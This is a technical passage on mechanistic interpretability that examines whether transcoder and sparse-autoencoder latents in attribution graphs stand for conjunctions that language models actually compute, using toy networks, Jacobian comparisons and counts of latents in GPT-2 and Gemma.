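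Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose a procedure that does separate the cases. They describe circuits using AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, which are plain sums, and combine two kinds of intervention. Noising starts from the intact run and corrupts one input. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one input. For an AND, corrupting one input has an effect, but restoring one alone has none. For a sum, both have an effect. For an OR, only restoring has an effect, because when one input is corrupted the other still activates the gate. The procedure can misclassify sums as ANDs or ORs if the cut-offs for what counts as an effect aren't comparable in the two runs.

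Chen and colleagues study connections between whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, but the same reasoning applies to latents. An attribution graph resembles noising because it takes gradients from a prompt where everything is present. According to their analysis, gradient methods of this kind recover the edges of both AND gates and sums. The graph therefore includes the inputs to a conjunction but shows them the same way as the inputs to a sum.

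Another way to tell them apart is to compare single removals with a joint one. For the AND, removing a costs 2, removing b costs 2, and removing both also costs 2, so the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. For the sum, they add up to exactly the joint effect. Components that back each other up deviate in the opposite direction, and two recent papers report examples in GPT-2 small:

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
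|---|---|---|
| Two early MLPs, on a task of completing a year with a later one | 0.891 | 1.107 |
| Eleven attention heads, on a task of choosing the right name | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The MLP figures come from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), and the interaction between the two MLPs is −0.216 by the formula used in the table of thresholds. The attention heads come from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which also tested a random set of equal size and found it roughly additive. The MLPs and the heads are both cases of redundancy, so they are closer to an OR than to an AND. They still show that interactions between real components can be large and that removing one component at a time doesn't measure those interactions.

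*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses a more general measure. It keeps random subsets of SAE latents and calculates the share of the variation in the model's behaviour that the latents' individual effects leave unexplained. In the example, with each source kept half the time, this share is 0 for the sum and one third for the AND. If each source is kept with probability p, the share for the AND is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is only about 5% at p = 0.9, so an additive model can fit well even when the latent is a strict AND.

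### When one latent stands for both sources

Now suppose that the dictionary has a latent c for "a and b", and that only c feeds the target. The graph then has one edge into the target, so no interaction between inputs can appear there. The measure of unexplained variation would be zero, because c is a single unit and its whole effect counts as an individual effect.

If a and b come from different tokens, the fork is one step earlier, at the inputs to c. The edges there again add up to a pre-activation, and c activates only if that sum exceeds its threshold. If one token supplies both features, as "short" does for the word and its first letter, the graph may have no fork.

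A latent like c can arise in three ways. The model may compute the conjunction at that layer, in which case the latent represents a real step. The model may keep a and b separate and additive throughout, in which case the conjunction exists only in the dictionary. Or the model may compute the conjunction somewhere else, in which case the dictionary represents it in the wrong place.

An invented conjunction doesn't necessarily show up in the reconstruction error. As in the SAE case, latents for "a without b", "b without a" and "a and b" can exactly reproduce an MLP output that is a plain sum of a and b. Each latent has a nonzero interaction between a and b, but these interactions cancel when the latents' contributions are added.

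The attribution graph for a prompt with both sources contains only one of the three latents, *c*, because the other two are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues list missing inactive latents among the main limitations of their graphs, and suggest looking for latents that are one ablation away from firing. The latent for "*b* without *a*" is one of these. Removing *a* from the model's input turns this latent on, which preserves *b*'s contribution, whereas deleting *c* removes the contributions of both *a* and *b*. Deleting *c* therefore overestimates what the model would lose without *a*.

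Cross-layer transcoders can shift a conjunction across more layers, since a latent that reads at layer 1 can write to the output of layer 10. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related shift on a prompt that asks which country has Copenhagen as its capital. Per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, followed by a chain in which the two kinds reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a path of seven Copenhagen latents with latents at layer 1, and the mutual reinforcement was no longer visible. If the original model also works by such reinforcement, they say, the shorter graph is mechanistically unfaithful. This shift doesn't require a conjunction, but the same freedom would let an early latent stand for a conjunction that the model completes much later. Toy networks with known weights have since shown that transcoders can both introduce spurious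 conjunctions and move existing ones.

To distinguish the three possibilities, a researcher has to measure the interaction in the original model's MLP outputs, using the same four situations as before. If the conjunction is real, the interaction first becomes clearly nonzero at the layer where c reads, and if the dictionary has moved the conjunction, this happens at another layer. If the conjunction exists only in the dictionary, the interaction stays near zero at every layer, even though c responds only to the joint case. The first layer with a clear interaction matters because the interaction can carry over from there to later layers.

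One way to produce the four situations is to ablate the features in the model, singly and then jointly. This requires a direction for each feature, which a dictionary with only a joint latent doesn't supply. The other way is to find inputs where only one of the features is present, such as "the" in a news story or another word in a proof. Such texts differ in many other respects, so the comparison needs averages over many of them. For "short" and "starts with S", natural inputs can't provide all four situations because "short" always starts with S, so only an intervention can separate the two features.

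Comparing latents with the model's weights is a partial check that doesn't need special inputs. Each MLP neuron is a nonlinear step in the model's own computation, so a latent that closely matches one neuron is less likely to be an artifact. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched 13 public transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder both align with the same neuron, at a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such latents account for between 58% and 83% of all latent activations. They also make up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers, for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, they make up a third of the nodes or less.

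The latents match the neurons only approximately. In one layer of a Gemma model, a typical matching latent fires about a third as often as its neuron, so its threshold excludes many inputs on which the neuron is active. The neurons in these models are also gated, so each one multiplies two readings of its input after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. At high activations, the result is close to a plain product. A product is a natural way to compute an AND, and a latent can approximate it by thresholding the sum of the two readings. In that case, the model would really compute a conjunction, though the neuron's exact rule would differ from the latent's.

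The latents without a matching neuron have much less support. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that these latents vary more between training runs, fail to match the MLP's Jacobian (its response to small changes in the input) and move less from their random starting values. They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases, each a conjunction of a word and the one before it. The best transcoder latent had the phrase as its top example in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for single neurons. Many phrase latents are therefore conjunctions that no single neuron cleanly computes. They aren't necessarily artifacts of the dictionary, because the model could spread the computation over several neurons.

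### From additive edges to an additive computation

Descriptions of attribution graphs sometimes omit the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a latent's activation as linear in the activations of the nodes before it, where strictly only the pre-activation is. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes the ReLUs among the nonlinearities it freezes, and calls the result "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. Someone who takes these descriptions literally could argue as follows:

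1. On a given prompt, the edges into each latent add up to its pre-activation.
2. A latent whose inputs add up in this way responds additively to each of them.
3. The latents carry out the same steps as the model.
4. The model's computation on that prompt is therefore additive.

The edges would add up for any model and any prompt, because freezing and replacing the nonlinear parts guarantees it, so their adding up is not evidence about the model. The argument also wrongly infers an additive response from additive inputs. The AND with a threshold of 1.5 has perfectly additive edges, but removing either source turns it off. Its response is additive only for changes too small to push it below its threshold, and removing a source is rarely such a small change. The claim that the latents carry out the model's steps also needs separate evidence, because an invented or moved conjunction would make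 it false.

Ameisen and colleagues don't make this argument. They describe the replacement model for a prompt as a very large neural network whose only nonlinearities are the ones applied to the latents' pre-activations, and say that edges account for a latent's activity "up to its activation threshold". On this view, every node is a nonlinear step, and the graph shows where each one occurs. This improves on the original MLP, where the same step may be spread over many neurons that nobody can interpret.

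Researchers can also study the firing rule of such a node. The encoder vector and the threshold are known, so they can calculate how far a latent's pre-activation exceeds its threshold on a given prompt. Removing a source turns the latent off if its edge is larger than this margin. In the example, the margin is 0.5 for the AND and 1.5 for the sum, so removing a source with an edge of 1 turns off the AND but not the sum. Researchers have to compare the margin across prompts, because a latent that only just fires will depend on nearly all of its inputs, whatever its rule. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each latent's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers, which describes its rule completely within that task. These plots also reflect a limit on the rules that a threshold on a sum can express.

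All of this describes the latent, and the original model may follow a different rule. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade claims about features, since the network may not use a feature that is easy to describe in words. Claims about what the network computes require an intervention and a measurement of what changes. For the semicolon latent, the margins on semicolons inside and outside citations would establish whether the latent is an AND. Finding out whether GPT-2 itself computes that AND would require comparing the output of its own MLP on the same semicolons and on other tokens in the same positions.

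## Toy networks whose transcoders use conjunctions the network does not

It is hard to prove that a latent stands for a conjunction that a language model does not compute, because nobody knows every conjunction the model does compute. Researchers can check this in a toy network with known weights, and two such experiments have found clear failures. In one, a transcoder learns a conjunction that its network never computes. In the other, a cross-layer transcoder computes a conjunction one layer before its network does. The toy models described above used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders.

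### An absolute-value network with one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts from a one-layer network that outputs the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. The network has two ReLU neurons per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each neuron takes input from at most one coordinate. Each output therefore depends on a single input, and the interaction between any two coordinates is exactly zero. Olah trained transcoders on inputs in which each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned almost exactly the network's own neurons.

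He then repeated one input. The point p has a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and a 0 everywhere else, and a set fraction of the training examples were exact copies of it. The network has no special unit for p, but the transcoder learned one:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here λ scales the latent's encoder vector and is not the sparsity weight. The encoder uses the dot product p·x, which is the sum of the first three coordinates. The bias b sets the threshold, and the decoder writes all three outputs at once.

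The latent has to output 1 when p·x is 3 to reproduce p, and 0 when p·x is 2 to ignore inputs with only two of the coordinates on. Setting λ to 1 and b to 2 meets both requirements and makes the latent a three-way AND for coordinates that are either 0 or 1. It rarely fires on ordinary inputs. Even when all three coordinates are nonzero, random values between −1 and 1 add up to more than 2 only once in 48 times.

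The transcoder kept latents for the three separate coordinates, but rotated their encoders so that they no longer fire on p. Suppose, for illustration, that the latent for the first coordinate now fires at ReLU(x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2), and the other two follow the same pattern. As in absorption, the general latents turn off when the specific one fires. The effect on the first three coordinates is as follows:

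| Input | Network's output | Active latents | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | One single-coordinate latent, at 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | Two single-coordinate latents, at ½ | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | The latent for p, at 1 | (1, 1, 1) |

The transcoder is wrong on the middle input, but this error adds little to the training loss if two of these coordinates are rarely on together.

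An attribution graph for p would have three edges of weight 1 into a single node, which would feed all three outputs. The correct graph has three separate chains, each from one input to one output. The difference matters to anyone who uses the graph to predict the effect of an intervention. Setting the first coordinate of p to zero removes only the first output of the network, but in this example it also halves the transcoder's other two outputs.

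### How repetition and sparsity combine

Olah varied the share of repeated examples and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determines whether a latent for p forms. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the penalty is s times the number of active latents, and a fraction r of the examples are copies of p. With latents that match the network's own neurons, three are active on p. The new latent replaces them with one, which lowers the average penalty by 2rs. It also introduces error on inputs like (1, 1, 0), but this error depends on how often ordinary coordinates overlap, not on s and hardly on r. The new latent therefore lowers the total loss once the product of r and s is large enough.

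In these experiments, Olah penalized the tanh of the activations, which approximates such a count because it levels off as a latent fires more strongly. With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoders filled their spare capacity with duplicate latents and were generally messier.

To track memorisation across these runs, Olah took each latent's output on p, measured the output's length along p's direction, and subtracted the largest of the output's first three coordinates. He counted negative results as zero. A latent that writes one coordinate scores 0, and a latent that writes all of p scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Olah calls the measure crude, and it would also give a score of about 0.15 to a latent that writes just two of the coordinates.

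Olah then examined a run in which 5% of the examples were copies of p, a level he chose because memorisation is only marginal there. The latent for p appeared, along with the three rotated latents. He describes the whole note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The failure is directly visible in the weights, so its existence needs little more support, but his explanation of when it occurs and his proposed remedy rest on one small problem.

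### Detecting the false conjunction from the Jacobian

On p itself, the network and the transcoder give the same output. They differ in how that output would respond to a small change in the input, which is what the Jacobian records. For the first three coordinates, with λ = 1, the two Jacobians at p are

$$J_{network} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{transcoder} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

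A small increase in x₂ changes only y₂ in the network, but it changes all three outputs equally in the transcoder, because one latent produces them all.

Olah has a more general reason for comparing Jacobians. The weights of two networks are awkward to compare directly, because reordering the neurons, or scaling up a neuron's input weights and scaling down its output weights to match, changes the weights but not the computation. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is the sum, over the active neurons, of the outer product of each neuron's output and input weights. Reordering and rescaling don't change this sum, and comparing Jacobians across many inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

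This suggests adding the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss, which Olah calls Jacobian matching. Computing two full matrices for every example would be too expensive, but the squared difference equals an average over random directions v:

$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{T}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{MLP}\,v - J_{T}\,v\rVert^2$$

This form holds when the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each training example then needs only one random direction, and ordinary backpropagation can compute the products.

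In the absolute-value problem, the additional term removed the latent for p, though the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated. A transcoder could also satisfy the new term without becoming more faithful, by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents fire so weakly that they add almost nothing to an L1 penalty, but they still contribute large terms to the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages this because it penalizes weak activations more heavily, relative to strong ones, than L1 does.

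Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian exactly. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, and those neurons also help to represent other features, the Jacobian contains the feature's own effect plus small effects on about nine other features. He expects it to have one large singular value and nine small ones. The small ones are a by-product of superposition, and a transcoder that copied them would be reproducing noise.

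Sparsity also limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the network's. Each active latent contributes a single outer product, so the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents, as *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) notes. To copy all ten singular values in Olah's example, a transcoder would need at least ten active latents for one feature, which would work against the sparsity that makes the dictionary readable.

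### A two-step circuit that becomes a lookup table

Olah also argues that a single-layer transcoder can't compute its output too differently from the layer it replaces, because that output has to match the true residual stream after just one nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms can reach the same sorted list in different ways, but if they had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation, they would probably be the same algorithm.

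Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, because their latents can write directly to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what happens when the original network needs two steps. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

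$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The neuron e gives 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron f does the same for the opposite case, so e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines the two results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

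The 16 possible inputs fall into four groups of four:

| a and b | c and d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differ | Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine values, from a to i, have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate the comparison.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly with an average of about two active latents per input, and no latent in layer 1 ever fired.

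Only eight of the latents in layer 0 were in use, and together they form a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, such as a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. Their first decoders set the values of e through h, and their second decoders set i. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and remove the corresponding intermediate values. Their negative weights on i also cancel whatever the first four contribute to i when the expression is false.

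The network computes an AND in layer 1, from the results of the two XORs, but the transcoder computes it in layer 0, from the raw inputs. Of the three possible origins of a conjunction latent described earlier, this is mainly the one where the dictionary puts a real conjunction in the wrong place. The conjunctions are also partly invented, because the transcoder has a latent for each of the four true inputs, while neuron i responds identically to all four and no neuron stands for any one of them.

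A graph built from this transcoder would have edges from a, b, c and d through layer-0 latents to i. It would show e, f, g and h beside i as outputs of the same latents, although in the network they cause i. By contrast, the layer-1 latents of a per-layer transcoder trained on the same network read only e, f, g and h, and they fired only when the expression was true.

### Is a perfect shortcut still wrong?

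When Lange and colleagues first posted the work online, one reader asked whether the result matters, since it may be acceptable to read a circuit from a one-layer solution that faithfully reproduces the network's outputs. Another reader considered unfaithfulness a problem only when it leads to false predictions about unseen inputs. This reader wanted the toy model to include an input on which the transcoder and the network disagree, and suggested that any input other than 1 and −1 would do.

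Lange replied that the test would be interesting, but that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than agreement on unseen inputs. For example, two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. An accurate description of how one program works would still be wrong about the other.

The Boolean network illustrates this better than either side mentioned. Four ReLU units in a single layer can compute i directly from the inputs:

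$$i = \sum_{s,t=\pm 1} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\bigr)$$

This formula agrees with the two-step network on all 16 inputs and on every other input with values between −1 and 1. They can differ outside that range. For example, when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d, the network gives i = 1 and the formula gives 0.

Lange and colleagues point out that blocking the path from layer 0's output to layer 1 stops the network from computing the expression. The shortcut's graph would predict no effect, because i doesn't depend on that path in the shortcut. This is the kind of false prediction that matters to the second reader, although it concerns a changed network rather than a new input. Researchers use circuits mostly to predict the effects of such changes. The trained transcoder's latents don't follow the shortcut's formula exactly, and Lange and colleagues don't report how the transcoder behaves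 on inputs other than 1 and −1.

### Why additional decoders cost so little

The transcoder had 32 latents available in layer 1 and used none of them. Lange and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. A latent in layer 0 has to fire anyway to reconstruct layer 0's output. If it can also write the correct value to layer 1, no layer 1 latent needs to fire.

In designs that fix the number of active latents, the second decoder costs nothing. ReLU and JumpReLU versions do charge for it, because they weight each activation by the length of the latent's decoder. But they measure this length after joining the decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the length is

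$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

A latent that writes equally to two layers therefore has a penalty of 1.41, while two separate latents would have a total penalty of 2. The reduction of 0.59 is the same as for a latent that combines two orthogonal features, because the parts of the long vector that belong to different layers are orthogonal. The reduction grows with the number of layers, and a latent that writes equally to ten has a penalty of 3.16, compared with 10 for a separate latent in each.

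Shortcuts should also have a disadvantage in size, because a shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one. The one-layer formula above needs four units for two pairs of inputs and 1,024 for ten pairs, one for each combination that makes the expression true. The two-step network needs only 21 neurons for ten pairs. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, and they expect depth to collapse only partially in real models. But a dictionary for a language model only has to cover the combinations that are common in its training text, not every possible one.

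### Signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma

If the penalty encourages latents to read early and write late, cross-layer transcoders for language models should have the most active latents in their first layers. Lange and colleagues trained one with 10,000 latents per layer on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text. They tuned it to average about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. Layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly under otherwise matching conditions had a similar number in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect GPT-2's activations.

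It doesn't show that the early latents are unfaithful, though. A cross-layer transcoder that correctly used one latent for each persistent feature, at the layer where the feature first appears, would also have more active latents in its early layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a persistent feature and a shortcut can look identical.

If they are right that the joined decoder length causes the imbalance, adding up the lengths for each layer separately should reduce it, and they consider this the most promising remedy. But a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3, a family of models from Alibaba, reported little difference in how active latents were spread over the layers. The experiment was informal, and the range of decoder lengths also changed, which complicates the comparison.

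For Gemma 2 2B, they compared a public cross-layer transcoder with public per-layer ones on memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. The write-up reports 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the caption of the corresponding plot, without explaining the difference. For each prompt, they summed the positive edges into the most likely output token, layer by layer from the first. The total grew roughly evenly with depth for the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from latents in layers 0 and 1 for the cross-layer transcoder.

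Part of this difference follows from how the graphs assign latents to layers. They count a cross-layer latent that reads at layer 1 as a layer 1 latent, even if it affects the output by writing at layer 20. The two sets of dictionaries also came from different developers, unlike the matched pair for GPT-2.

In a separate preliminary check, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared latents with the model's own neurons. They measured how much of each latent's squared decoder length goes to later layers in two public cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The share was generally above 80% for latents that resemble no neuron. In late layers, it was around 50% for a distinct group of latents whose encoders match a neuron. Across all layers examined, the more a latent resembled a neuron, the less it tended to write to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

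They read this as a sign that the connections across layers don't follow the model's computation. It fits the shortcut explanation. But a feature that the model really builds up over several layers would also need a latent that writes to several layers, and it might not match any single neuron either.

### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The most detailed example from a language model concerns the MIT licence, a standard text included with much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues built graphs for this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got different explanations.

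In the per-layer graph, one group of late latents promotes every form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". Another group fires in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Neither group alone singles out "sell", but the sum of their contributions to the output scores does. On this account, the model combines its general knowledge of verb lists with something specific to the licence.

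The cross-layer graph also has latents for forms of "sell", but nothing that corresponds to the group for present-tense verbs. Its important latents receive most of their input from layers 0 and 1, where latents either identify individual tokens or fire on everything. This graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the sequence.

Lange and colleagues tested whether the missing group represents something general. They had a language model write 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that didn't. The latents fired where expected in 11 of the first set and in none of the second. Pushing them in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". It had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, changing the predictions to words like "publishing" and "printing".

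These results are good evidence that the model can use this information about verb form and does so outside the memorised text, so a graph that leaves it out is missing something. The results don't establish how the model normally arrives at "sell" in the MIT licence, and Lange and colleagues admit that the cross-layer account could be correct for this prompt. This particular cross-layer transcoder, with its limited number of latents, may also just have failed to learn the group, as one reader objected. Lange replied that the penalty encourages such omissions and that further case studies were under way to support the claim.

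### What hand-built networks can't establish about frequency

Both toy experiments were unusually favourable to memorisation. Copies of p made up 5% of the examples in Olah's closer look, and each of the 16 Boolean inputs makes up 6.25% of the possibilities. The Boolean transcoder also had more latents in layer 0 than there were inputs to memorise. Few contexts in ordinary text recur nearly as often. The word "the" might account for 5% of tokens, but its activation vector differs from one context to the next. If Olah's product rule held for language models, an input a hundred times rarer would need a hundred times the sparsity pressure to get its own latent, but nobody has shown that the rule holds there.

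Language models themselves also memorise some texts. Olah points out that when a model has done so, a transcoder should have a latent for that particular input. We therefore couldn't work out how many such latents in a trained dictionary are false by counting them, because the same latent could be correct for one model and false for another.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer* that toy models with hand-crafted tasks don't process natural language, so it is unclear whether the findings transfer to real models. To narrow this gap, they trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but passes on only the eight most active, so the true units of each step are known. These neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss.

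They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer with the same number of latents and the same number active at once. It left only 1% of the output's variation unexplained, but the average cosine similarity between the neurons' true output vectors and the closest transcoder decoder vectors was only 0.709. An SAE trained on the layer's output did worse, at 0.465.

So a transcoder can predict language-model activations very accurately and still divide the computation into somewhat different units than the network does. But this doesn't show that sparsity created false conjunctions, because a transcoder of this size could have copied the layer's own neurons and reached zero error with eight active latents. Training failed to find this solution, which was at least as good as the one it found, whereas in Olah's problem the false latent lowers the loss.

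Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar gap without any sparsity penalty. They trained student MLPs to imitate one 10,240-neuron layer of Gemma 3 4B. A student with the same design and width learned close matches for 72.6% of the layer's neurons. That share fell to 28.2% at half the width and 6.3% at a quarter. At an eighth of the width, under 1% of the neurons had a match, but the student still explained 85% of the variation in the layer's output. Several student neurons can together approximate a neuron that none of them resembles.

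Olah's test, which compares Jacobians, might measure the problem in real transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied it to Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Latents that closely match a neuron account for nearly all of this agreement, and the remaining latents alone reach only about 0.05. In the 18-layer Anthropic model, Lindsey and colleagues found that agreement appeared to worsen as transcoders grew larger. Both results would make sense if many latents were conjunctions that the network does not use.

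The limit on rank could also explain much of the low score. If the response of Gemma 3 4B's MLP were spread evenly over all 2,560 dimensions of its activation vectors, even the best possible Jacobian from 64 active latents would have a cosine similarity of only √(64/2560), or 0.16. Real responses are less evenly spread, so the true maximum is higher, by an unknown amount. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones. In late layers, the Jacobian of these neurons matched the full MLP's at least as well as the transcoder's did. A set of genuine units can thus score low just because it is sparse, so we can't infer from the score alone how many latents are false.

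## How many latents in trained dictionaries stand for combinations

It would help to know how many combination latents there are before asking how many are false. The closest surveys count different things, and none gives the overall share of latents that stand for combinations.

### "The" in narrower and narrower contexts

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has only 512 neurons. They browsed the latents rather than applying a formal rule, and they were surprised by how many token-in-context latents they found. Besides the hundred or so for "the", they saw the same pattern for "a", "of" and full stops.

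The contexts become narrower as the dictionary grows. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a latent for "the" in any mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in text about machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", another for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". A latent in a larger dictionary can also merge parts of several latents in a smaller one, so these refinements don't form a neat tree.

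Some latents in the small dictionaries fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The model can learn what tends to follow "P" without using its MLP, so a latent for "P" there seemed unnecessary. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the next token. They concluded that the small dictionary had merged these, in line with their conjecture that the finer latents are closer to the model's own features. But the model could instead have separate features for the token and the context, and the sparsity penalty could lead larger dictionaries to learn latents for their combinations.

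As a control, they also shuffled the entries of every weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. This dictionary had many latents for single tokens, and others they could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as LaTeX or code. So coherent latents for contexts apparently depend on what the model has learned, though latents for single tokens can arise without it. The control doesn't show whether the trained model computes a conjunction, because the dictionary could also form a coherent latent by combining the model's separate features for the word and the context.

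Similar latents also appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its closest match was 0.72. The latents are therefore reproducible, but they could still be artifacts, because applying the same penalty to the same kind of data could produce the same artifacts again.

### What the predictions would have to show

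Bricken and colleagues note that the finer latents differ in the words they promote as well as in the text they fire on. But lists of promoted words can't separate the two explanations. Suppose that "the" raises the scores of nouns in general, and that a machine-learning context raises the scores of "dataset", "train" and "overfit". Adding the two effects puts "dataset" near the top because both raise its score. A token-in-context latent that only adds these two effects would therefore promote much the same words as one that represents a real interaction.

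To show that the model itself treats the pair as special, a researcher would have to find an effect on the predictions beyond that sum. Let L be the logit of "denominator" minus the logit of some neutral word. The test is then the same contrast as before:

$$L(1,1) - L(1,0) - L(0,1) + L(0,0)$$

The first number again stands for "the" and the second for the mathematical context. In the earlier invented example, the two separate effects multiply to a factor of 100. If the model instead made "denominator" 400 times as likely, the interaction would be the natural logarithm of 400/100, or 1.39.

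This is hard to measure because removing "the" from a text means putting another token in its place. If that token is "a", which also precedes nouns, most of the effect of "the" cancels out. A verb could give a quite different result. The comparison therefore needs many replacement tokens as well as many texts.

Even a clear interaction might not come from the MLP, where these latents are. An attention head at "the" can attend to earlier mathematical words, so its output depends on both the token and the context. Bricken and colleagues note that attention heads can largely implement functions of two inputs, while an MLP is well placed to detect conjunctions of many tokens. A researcher would have to measure the MLP's contribution to the logits separately before attributing the interaction to a latent.

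### Counting latents for single tokens

A latent that stands for one word in every context is the opposite of a token-in-context latent, so a count of these single-word latents might seem to limit how many latents could stand for combinations. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 3.9 million SAE latents from six language models. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million latents from five models and reports largely the same patterns.

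Cho and colleagues start from the 20 tokens that activate a latent most. One word and its variants must fill at least 60% of this list, and the second-highest activation must be at most 70% of the highest. The word must also be a complete word, not a fragment. The count for GPT-2 small depends heavily on these choices:

| Minimum drop from highest to second-highest activation | Minimum share of list for one word | Complete words only | Latents | Relative to one layer's width | Share of all latents |
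|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 60% | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 60% | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 40% | 70% | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues calculate the percentages by dividing a count from all twelve layers by the 24,576 latents in a single layer. As shares of all 294,912 latents, the figures are one-twelfth as large. By itself, requiring complete words reduces the count more than tenfold.

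Of the 364 latents, 331 are in layer 0 and only 17 in layer 1. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 represents the identity of the token before attention brings in information from other tokens. If so, the concentration is unsurprising, since layer 0 would have no context for a latent to combine with the word.

The dictionaries also change abruptly after layer 0. In GPT-2, about 87% of layer 0 latents have no close match in layer 1 (no decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.3), but only 16% of layer 1 latents lack one in layer 2. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures are 83% and 52%. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* describes the shift in GPT-2 as consistent with a boundary between token identity and compositional processing. That is plausible, but the measurement compares only the directions the latents write. New directions could belong to combinations of token and context,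 or to context features unrelated to any particular token.

Single-token latents become rarer in larger models. Relative to one layer's width, their number falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. The two Gemma models give the cleanest comparison because they share a tokenizer.

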